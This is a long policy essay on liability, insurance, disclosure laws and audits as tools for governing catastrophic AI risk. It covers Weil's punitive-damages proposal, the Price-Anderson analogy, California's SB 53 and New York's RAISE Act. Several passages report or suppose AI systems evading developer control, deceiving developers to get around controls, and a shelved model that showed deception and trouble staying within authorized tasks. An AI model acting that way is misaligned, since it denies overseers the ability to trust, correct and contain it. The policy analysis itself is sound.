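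But the same paper considers a regulator who knows something about the danger that the firms don't. An intelligence agency may well know more than a software company about how close a terrorist group is to making a pathogen. If developers underestimate the danger, the prospect of damages will deter them too little, even when they could pay those damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks overconfidence is common in the AI industry because the industry is young and full of venture-backed startups.

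The most serious problem for liability here is that a frontier model might do far more damage than its developer could pay for. Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof. Shavell notes that large firms can be judgment-proof too, since it depends on how a firm's assets compare with the harm.

To win a lawsuit, a victim must usually show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose a criminal got help from one of four similar chatbots, and the evidence doesn't show which. Each developer is 25 percent likely to be responsible, so none of them pays, and a developer who foresees this has less reason to be careful. Shavell describes an alternative that courts have sometimes used, proportional liability, under which each would pay a quarter of the damages. That would help with untraceable harm, but not with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

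Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation because courts act only after harm occurs, while regulators also have to check on people who will never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, makes this point even about negligence, where judges have to examine conduct in detail. The saving is large when there are millions of drivers or shopkeepers to check. With only a handful of frontier developers, inspecting them all would cost little compared with what is at stake.

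Shavell thought that societies had mostly chosen the right tool for each kind of risk, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to liability and directly restricting serious hazards to health and the environment. AI models create both kinds of risk. A chatbot that libels a mayor is an ordinary case for the courts, but one that helps someone make a pathogen is closer to a serious hazard such as toxic waste.

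He also found that combining liability and regulation is often best. When firms can pay for much of the harm they might do, but not all of it, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of lawsuits will lead the riskiest firms to do more than the standard requires. A dynamist could take this as an argument for combining a modest rule with strong liability. But if firms can pay for very little of the harm, or victims hardly ever sue, liability adds nothing to what regulation achieves alone.

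### A precaution nobody buys

An example with invented figures shows how far expected liability can fall below expected harm. A developer worth $200 billion is about to release a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only a thousandth of $200 billion, or $200 million. A precaution that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would reduce expected harm by $5 billion but the developer's expected liability by only $100 million, so the developer skips it.

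This developer knows the odds exactly and faces a court that never makes a mistake, but it has too little to lose. Under strict liability, the developer would have to be worth more than $2 trillion before it would buy the precaution. Under negligence, $1 trillion would be enough if the court's standard required the precaution, because buying it would then remove the whole liability instead of half. A few technology companies have been worth that much on the stock market, but their shares would be very unlikely to keep their value through a $10 trillion disaster they had caused.

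Real executives have other reasons to be careful, such as their consciences and the risk that they and their families might be among the victims. Shavell adds that someone with no money to lose may still fear prison. But executives may also believe that a rival will take the market if they delay, and Trout lists this race for market share as one reason companies spend too little on safety.

One of Shavell's remedies for the judgment-proof problem is a tax equal to the expected harm. The developer above could afford a $10 billion tax even though it could never pay $10 trillion in damages. The precaution would cut the tax by $5 billion, so the developer would buy it. But an official would have to estimate the risk of every model before any harm occurred, and liability was attractive partly because no official had to do that.

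### Paying early for the catastrophe

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil) argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate, which ordinary damages leave out. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, in cases where a developer has caused a lesser harm of a related kind. These would "pull forward" the expected liability for the catastrophe, so that the developer pays while it still exists and has the money.

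In a simplified version of the calculation, the court sets punitive damages at *eU/a*. Here *U* is the expected harm that the developer could never pay for, *a* is the chance of the smaller accident, and *e* is what economists call an elasticity, which measures how closely the two risks are connected. If measures that cut the smaller risk by 10 percent also cut the catastrophic risk by 10 percent, *e* is 1, and if they don't reduce the catastrophic risk, *e* is zero.

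In the example, *U* is $9.8 billion, the expected harm of $10 billion minus the $0.2 billion that the developer already expects to pay. Suppose the weakness that could cause the catastrophe also creates a 1-in-20 chance of a smaller accident costing $500 million. If *e* is 1, the punitive damages for the smaller accident are $9.8 billion divided by 1/20, or $196 billion. A $1 billion precaution that halves both risks now saves the developer about $5 billion in expected liability, nearly all of it from the smaller accident, so the developer buys the precaution.

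Developers could respond by preventing the small accidents and ignoring the large one. A company might, for instance, train its model to avoid the embarrassing errors that lead to lawsuits without fixing whatever might make it dangerous in a crisis. Weil acknowledges this problem. He would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. For this reason, he says the formula should put heavy weight on the elasticity.

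The proposal works only if there are smaller accidents to punish. If the $500 million accident also had only a 1-in-1,000 chance, the formula would give an award of $9.8 trillion, which the developer could not pay, so it would skip the precaution again. American courts might not allow even the $196 billion award. It is 392 times the harm in the case, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional.

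Weil's rule still lets people act without permission, and it applies to whoever causes the harm. But it gives up much of what made strict liability attractive, because the court can no longer just count the damage. It has to estimate the probability and size of a disaster that hasn't happened, and how closely that disaster resembles the accident that did. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would award about $20 billion instead of $196 billion. A developer could hardly plan around a range that wide. Legislators could make awards predictable by publishing a table of multipliers, but they would then have to guess at the same quantities themselves.

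Still, a court would make its estimate after an accident, with access to the developer's records and with experts on both sides challenging each other's figures. It would be better placed to estimate than a licensing official before release, but it isn't obvious that its estimate would be good enough to decide whether a company survives.

### When an insurer can say no

A developer could also insure itself against the harm it can't pay for, but it has little reason to. Shavell gives the example of someone with $10,000 who might face a $100,000 judgment. Full insurance would make that person pay premiums for $90,000 of losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Advocates therefore want to make insurance compulsory. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's full proposal as combining strict liability, punitive damages, and insurance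 requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

If an insurer could cover the whole $10 trillion and base the premium on the risk, the developer in the example would pay about $10 billion. The precaution would cut the premium to $5 billion, so the developer would take it. This works only if the insurer can see what the developer is doing. If it can't, Shavell warns, compulsory insurance makes matters worse because a fully insured developer pays nothing for being careless, a problem economists call moral hazard.

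Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that did not fund the article, collects evidence on whether insurers reduce accidents. Some have audited their customers, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter laws. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to complete box-checking exercises that protect them from lawsuits. Trout expects insurers to be most useful against catastrophes that injure bystanders, who, unlike customers, can't punish a company by buying something else.

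For frontier AI, he recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. He would like a single specialized insurer to cover a few major developers, ideally as a mutual, which is owned by its customers. Members of a mutual pay for one another's disasters, so they have a reason to monitor one another. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. He doubts that such a market would appear unless governments created it.

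Drivers in most places must carry insurance, but few people think of car insurers as licensing authorities. A driver refused by one company can try another, and the requirement is in effect a general rule that people who endanger others must be able to pay for the harm. Competing AI insurers could work the same way. They would also have a better reason than officials to judge risks accurately, since they would lose money by insuring dangerous developers or turning away safe ones.

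Trout's single insurer, however, could effectively ban a developer by refusing to cover it, because the developer would have nowhere else to go. If the insurer were a mutual, a newcomer would need the approval of its established competitors. On Postrel's criteria, that may be worse than a government license, because officials aren't trying to sell a rival model. Trout has good reasons for wanting one insurer, since competing insurers tend to cut prices and standards to gain customers, but the lack of competition that would help it regulate effectively would also make it a gatekeeper.

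Competition wouldn't solve the problem of size either. No insurer has anything close to $10 trillion. An insurer can lose only its own capital, so it too is judgment-proof for losses above that amount, and its premiums won't reflect them.

### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s the United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. It wanted private companies to build power stations, which could cause accidents that no insurer would fully cover. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the resulting law, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, made reactor operators strictly liable and combined private with public insurance, with the federal government as a backstop. The Act and similar laws elsewhere send all claims to the operator, so victims needn't work out whether the operator or a supplier was to blame. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the Act caps liability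 at the most insurance that the nuclear industry can get.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes much the same for AI. Developers of frontier models would bear strict and exclusive liability, up to a cap, for disasters he calls "Critical AI Occurrences." Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay. If the law sets the cap well above a developer's wealth and requires the developer to insure up to that amount, the developer has more at stake than before, so the cap need not encourage carelessness.

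He is right about the direction, but the cap would have to exceed $2 trillion to change the outcome in the example. With a cap of $1 trillion and insurance priced by the risk, the precaution would save the developer $0.5 billion in premiums but still cost $1 billion.

The public bears any loss above a liability cap, whether or not the state compensates victims. Postrel objects to experiments that protect the people running them from failure, and a state guarantee gives developers that protection unless they pay for it. The government could charge a fee based on each model's danger, but this would amount to Shavell's tax, and officials would have to estimate the danger to set it.

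Nuclear law is also a poor example of liability without permission, because American reactors need a federal license as well as insurance. The liability rules developed alongside one of the strictest permit systems in the country. Reactors are also easier to insure than AI in one respect, because they stay in one place and instruments can detect a release of radiation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what would count as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes.

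### Bills and lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has endorsed liability in public statements. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable was "the best way to guarantee safety." *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, also prefers existing liability law to new rules.

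Existing law may not do what supporters of liability expect. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which prosecutors would struggle to provide when an AI agent acts by itself. Weil told Bloomberg that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could go to prison. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, adds that few precedents establish how careful developers have to be, or how to divide the blame between a developer and the business that uses its model.

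On October 9, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It said it would not tolerate delay but did not specify the consequences. Developers can't plan around this threat of official displeasure as they could around a liability rule.

Members of Congress have proposed various ways to fill the gap, including the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025. The act would treat AI systems as products. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists the possible claims against developers, including defective design, failure to warn and strict liability. A company that only deploys a system could ask to leave the case if the system's developer is available and solvent, so the drafters had at least considered who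 can pay.

A year later, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed a bill that would create civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking abilities, a standard close to negligence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by making developers pay even if they took reasonable care. It would also make suing easier for third parties, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

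*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It would impose strict liability when a frontier model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures 500, does $1 billion in property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Developers could not argue that a model had "acted on its own" or use contracts to shift the cost to smaller businesses.

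The bill is less general than the law on dynamite and tigers because it names a technology and a specific number of operations. It could instead have covered anyone who causes a catastrophe through an abnormally dangerous activity. Its list of main provisions also includes no insurance requirement, so the bill alone wouldn't lead the developer in the example to buy the precaution.

Other proposals combine liability with regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Shavell also recommends combining liability with regulation, but he calls for a modest regulatory standard, and a power to block releases goes beyond that.

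The White House's legislative framework would limit developers' liability. In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Jenner & Block explains that under the framework, states could still enforce general laws against AI developers but should not penalize them when third parties misuse a model. The firm compares this to the statutory protection for gun manufacturers. Such protection would rule out a state claim against the developer in the pathogen case, where a third party always does the harm.

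Since January 2026, California law has barred developers and users of AI from defending against a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

Courts are meanwhile hearing smaller cases. By August 2026, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. In an earlier case, Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech, and the judge replied that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that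 the remark, if higher courts agree, would also weaken AI companies' claims to the immunity that Section 230 gives websites. These suits will help settle whether a model counts as a product, but because they concern harm to users, they will not settle who pays when a model injures thousands of people who never used it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A separate directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European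 Parliament were divided over reviving the AI liability proposal.

### Fear of lawsuits

Vague liability can discourage useful experiments as effectively as a ban. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that one AI bill would allow claims over a "manifestly unreasonable" design without defining the term. According to Shavell's analysis, companies that can't predict the standard of care a court will apply tend to take too much care, because a little extra spending may save them from a very large judgment. The White House framework also criticizes "open-ended liability."

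Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special penalties for using AI will deter people from adopting it and favor wealthy organizations over startups and nonprofits. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) says the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set back both American AI and the economy.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the AI LEAD Act responds that the bill prescribes no particular steps, so companies can keep innovating. But developers still don't know which steps are enough. Strict liability addresses this concern better, because liability depends only on whether the developer's model caused the harm, and the developer doesn't have to predict a court's view of reasonable care. A high threshold for strict liability, such as the Future of Life Institute's, also excludes ordinary mistakes. Liability is also meant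 to discourage some releases, since those that do more harm than good shouldn't happen.

Open release is the hardest case. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone run and alter the model, and can't undo the release. The institute's bill would hold that developer strictly liable, for five years, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving altered versions. The bill's defenders can say that developers should think hard before making a release they can't undo.

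But the developer of an open model usually earns only a small part of what the model is worth to other people. Suppose a release would bring its users $3 billion in benefits and its developer $100 million, with an expected harm of $500 million. Strict liability would stop the release, although the world would be much better off with it. Trout argues that the wider benefits of frontier AI are a reason to keep premiums affordable, which in practice means someone else pays part of the cost.

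The threat of damages would hardly deter a small nonprofit with almost no assets from publishing the same weights. Compulsory insurance would affect the nonprofit, but if no insurer will cover a model that nobody can recall, the requirement becomes a ban on releasing it.

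## The view that disclosure, audits and competing standards qualify

The threat of damages may not deter a developer with no money, but that developer can still disclose what its tests found. Some supporters of AI regulation would therefore start by having developers publish their safety plans and test results, having outsiders check them, and letting companies, auditors and governments try different ways of managing the danger. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, has made the fullest attempt to judge such policies by Postrel's criteria. She read Postrel's book on Thierer's recommendation, and in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025) she writes that it does a surprisingly good job of explaining the fights over AI safety in 2023 and 2024.

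### Toner's sorting of AI policies

Critics often accuse people who worry about AI of fearing technology, or risk in general. Toner finds this an odd description of the early adopters she knows, who like bets with a small chance of a huge payoff. She thinks the critics are really objecting to a taste for control. Her main example is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would destroy civilization, and Bostrom argues that a society generally able to survive black balls would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. Toner allows that he may have been exploring a possibility rather than recommending it. But she thinks many people in AI safety share the assumption that only central control can handle a very dangerous technology.

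She also considers it stasist to believe that the world would be safer with only a few leading AI projects, or just one, or to hope to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous models in few hands. Another of her examples is the 2023 campaign to license the training of frontier models, an idea she had helped study in workshops and thought unworkable at the time. She even objects to asking people for their "theory of victory," because people who plan for a single end state may neglect what should happen after it.

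When people ask Toner what she would do about black balls, she answers that we are probably doomed if they exist. Her better argument is that many dangerous technologies are probably dark gray, and the harm they do depends on the society that receives them. A model that helps someone design a virus is less dangerous in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and can make vaccines quickly. This is a good reason not to plan only for the worst case, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to do about a particular model that looks very dark.

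Toner matches several policies to Postrel's criteria. She says transparency and whistleblower protection give people better information to act on, help companies make credible commitments, and make criticism easier. Independent audits also make commitments more credible, and they might count as nested rules because auditors can develop their own standards. Open models let many people use, test and study AI without asking its developer. Toner also favors technologies that defend against other technologies, but says she can't easily connect them to any of the five criteria.

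None of her matches involves Postrel's preference for rules about generic units, probably because disclosure laws have the same trouble with generality as compute thresholds. Disclosure passes the other tests much more easily because it leaves the decision to build or release a model with the developer. But it helps remove a danger only if somebody reads the report and can do something about it.

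Toner thinks dynamists can't ignore the dangers. If AI systems took over, or a few people used them to seize power, everyone else would lose the chance for open-ended trial and error, however inventive the machines were. She also thinks preventing this by concentrating power in a few hands would be a failure. Where readers would expect solutions, she writes that she doesn't "really have them."

She makes one exception to her support for open models, saying there should be "some precautionary friction before releasing frontier models openly." She calls the exception narrow but doesn't specify the friction. It could be a month's public notice, which would give critics time to object but leave the decision with the developer. It could also be a requirement to get an official's consent, which would be a license even if it covered only one kind of release. Her reason is presumably that a developer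 can't take back weights that strangers have copied. If so, the same reason might justify friction before other irreversible steps.

### What California and New York require

Two states have enacted much of this program. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described it as a blueprint for other states. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. She thought the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), they bring the act close to California's. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

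Both laws apply to developers that train models using more than a set amount of computation, and the main duties fall on those with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. A company that only uses someone else's model, or builds an app on it, has no duties under either law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model's abilities could be catastrophic, what it does about such a model, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects the weights from theft. It must also cover models used only internally. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) repeats this list almost word for word, but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each item.

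Both legislatures left developers to choose the capability thresholds and the safeguards. One developer may rely on filters and another on checking its customers' identities, as long as each publishes its approach and sticks to it. On this point the laws fit Postrel's criteria very well, because they leave the choice to people who know the model and let outsiders compare the results.

A developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They don't need anyone's approval before releasing the model.

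Both states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

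Developers have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If people are in imminent danger, developers have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. But most of the definition requires that serious harm has already happened. The theft of a frontier model's weights, for example, counts in either state only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an agent broke into another company's computers and did $10 million of damage, that would probably not count unless the agent had deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

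This is an odd gap in laws meant to help people learn before a disaster. Pilots and airlines learn much from near misses, and the general-law writers' main complaint about AI statutes is that legislators have no experience to draw on. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which may fill part of the gap. But both those summaries and the incident reports are confidential. California will publish only anonymous totals each year, starting in 2027. In New York, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, a report that the state's AI office passes to another agency is exempt from public-records requests. Officials can learn from such reports, but the independent researchers and rival companies Postrel would want to hear from cannot. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide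 Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing them with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use, which would at least widen the official audience.

California's whistleblower rules partly make up for this secrecy. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, if they have reasonable cause to believe so. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the whistleblower monthly updates. The new protection doesn't cover an engineer on another team who notices something alarming,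 although California's older whistleblower law still applies.

Penalties in California can reach $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and gives injured people no right to sue under the act. Both states can penalize a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. Smaller developers are exempt from these penalties, though they too must publish basic reports and disclose incidents. For the smallest company that can be fined, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

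New York goes further by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The statement lists the developer's offices, contacts and major owners, and the developer must help pay for the office that collects it. This resembles a permit, since operating without the statement costs $1,000 a day. But the section doesn't require officials to judge whether a model is safe, so it is closer to registering a car than to passing a driving test. Officials can ask for more, because the statement must contain whatever information the office requires, and the regulator has broad power to write rules that California's agency lacks.

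New York is now implementing the law. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened, and StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) adds that the new unit will also help develop policy. The oversight office had made its first full-time hire in September, when Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch," according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). That remark would make a dynamist uneasy, because an office that begins by collecting plans may in time start to write them.

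### Audits and competing verifiers

Publication helps only if the published account is true. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to hire independent auditors every year to check that they were following their own safety rules, according to the State Assembly's analysis. The requirement would have taken effect in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, but legislators dropped it from the final law. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as modeled on the California and New York laws. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reports that it adds an annual independent audit of developers' safety practices.

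An auditor who checks a company against its own rules can't do much if the rules are poor. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, therefore proposes that private bodies set the rules too, in competition with one another. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate for a certain kind of accident, and license private regulators to work out their own methods for achieving them. Every AI developer would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators but could switch to another. The government would monitor the regulators' results and take away the license of any that fell short.

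The plan can be called dynamist even though Postrel objects to rules that control outcomes. A limit on accidents leaves open what people build and who builds it, much as a noise limit does for a factory. The plan also deals sensibly with the knowledge problem. Governments struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, and a private regulator with better tests could win customers by wasting less of their time.

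Ball, who in 2023 had wanted no AI-specific laws, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government body would authorize private organizations to set standards and certify developers. Certified developers would get protection from tort claims when customers misuse their models. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. The attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations," and certification would give developers a defense against some lawsuits over injury or property damage.

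An obvious objection is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Suppose a strict verifier costs a developer $40 million a year in fees and delays, and a lax one costs $10 million. The strict one would prevent $500 million in expected harm to strangers, but the developer saves $30 million by choosing the lax one. Competition works well for kosher certification because the people who care whether food is kosher are the ones buying it, so a certifier known to be lax is worth little to a food company. But the people who might die from an engineered virus don't buy anything from the verifier, and may not buy anything from the developer either.

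In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for false pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors became 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

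Lawmakers could copy this for AI, but random assignment takes away the developer's choice of verifier, which was supposed to make verifiers improve. Letting developers choose whose standards to adopt while someone else picks the auditor might preserve some competition. Another option is to let whoever would pay for a disaster choose the verifier. Fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories when it began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s, and they had a financial reason to reject wiring that could burn down the buildings they covered. The same arrangement for AI would run into the limits on insurance described above.

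Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to remove lax private regulators. This should work for harms that happen often enough to count, such as fraud by AI agents, because officials can soon see from the figures which regulators' clients cause too much of it. It works badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a regulator oversees five developers, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. After ten years, there is about a 95 percent chance that none has happened, in which case the regulator's record will look as good as that of a competitor whose clients are a hundred times safer. To tell the two apart, officials would have to judge the regulators' tests and methods directly. That would require much of the expertise that governments lack, which was one reason for using private regulators.

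Ball's proposal gives developers a reason to care about their verifier's quality. If the government finds a verifier negligent and revokes its authorization, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. The incentive is clever, but it depends on officials noticing the negligence in time. The protection also has the same flaw as the White House's proposed shield for developers, since it would defeat the families' claim in the pathogen case. Ball would withhold protection from developers guilty of serious misconduct, but an honest developer with a mediocre verifier would keep it. A milder version would treat certification as evidence of reasonable care and let the families try to rebut it.

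### Do companies follow their own rules?

Safety frameworks are the clearest example of nested rules in AI policy. Companies wrote them before any law required them, and each company can revise its own as it learns. California and New York have now placed a general duty above these specific rules, much as Postrel recommends.

However, a company can revise a rule because the rule has become inconvenient. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should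 do, and committed to publishing regular risk reports. Other changes have added duties, such as the threshold Google DeepMind added in September 2025 for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

A decent argument supports the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI. A careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, and a modest promise that a company will keep is better than a stricter one that nobody expects it to keep. But the changes also show how little one company's rules can do in a race. The Alanya fishers keep to their rota because each boat stays out of the others' spots in return for having its own, whereas an AI developer that slows down can't count on getting anything in return.

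Company standards sometimes stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

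Giving up a planned release is costly, so OpenAI's decision to do so is real evidence that a developer's own rules can bind it. The threat of a $1 million penalty can hardly explain the decision. But a deceptive model that ignores instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI's customers would have noticed fairly quickly. The harder test of such rules will be a model that pleases its customers but endangers other people. OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders have to trust that it would make the same decision again.

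California's SB 53 makes frameworks somewhat more binding. A company that broke its framework used to risk embarrassment, or perhaps a claim that it had misled people, and now it risks a penalty. But the law lets a developer change its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that wants to release a model its framework forbids can therefore rewrite the framework, release the model and publish the justification a few weeks later. The penalty may also encourage lawyers to write vague frameworks that are hard to break.

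Legislators could address the timing by requiring developers to publish a weaker framework 30 days before relying on it. Companies could still revise their rules as they learn, and tighten them at once, but employees and critics could object before a weaker version took effect. This would add very little of what Toner calls friction. It wouldn't stop a determined company, and the strangers at risk would gain only a chance to persuade someone else to act.

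### The states and Washington

State legislatures can compete much as verifiers do. Illinois has required audits and California has chosen not to, so in a few years other states may be able to see whether the audits found anything. The federal government has spent much of the past year trying to narrow this competition, arguing that developers need one predictable rule.

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, explain that the order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband grants from states that have them. It directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for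 AI models, which could in principle replace the states' standards. The order followed failed attempts in Congress to block state AI laws by statute.

The administration has continued this approach without a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act in May with a weaker law based mainly on notices, before any court ruled on challenges from Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department.

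A dynamist has little reason to like this kind of preemption. It discourages states from experimenting and doesn't give developers a predictable rule. A company must either obey a state law that federal officials call invalid, or disobey it and rely on a legal theory that judges may reject. Companies could plan much better under a statute.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act in a June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. In return, the leading developers would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and one safety group thought it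 did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general law and protect children. In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

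California's legislators have used preemption themselves. SB 53 overrides any city or county law passed since the start of 2025 that specifically addresses how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Enforcement in Europe

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it leaves them some choice about how. They can sign a code of practice that the European Commission arranged with industry and outside experts, or show in some other way that they comply. Developers that don't sign must still obey the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

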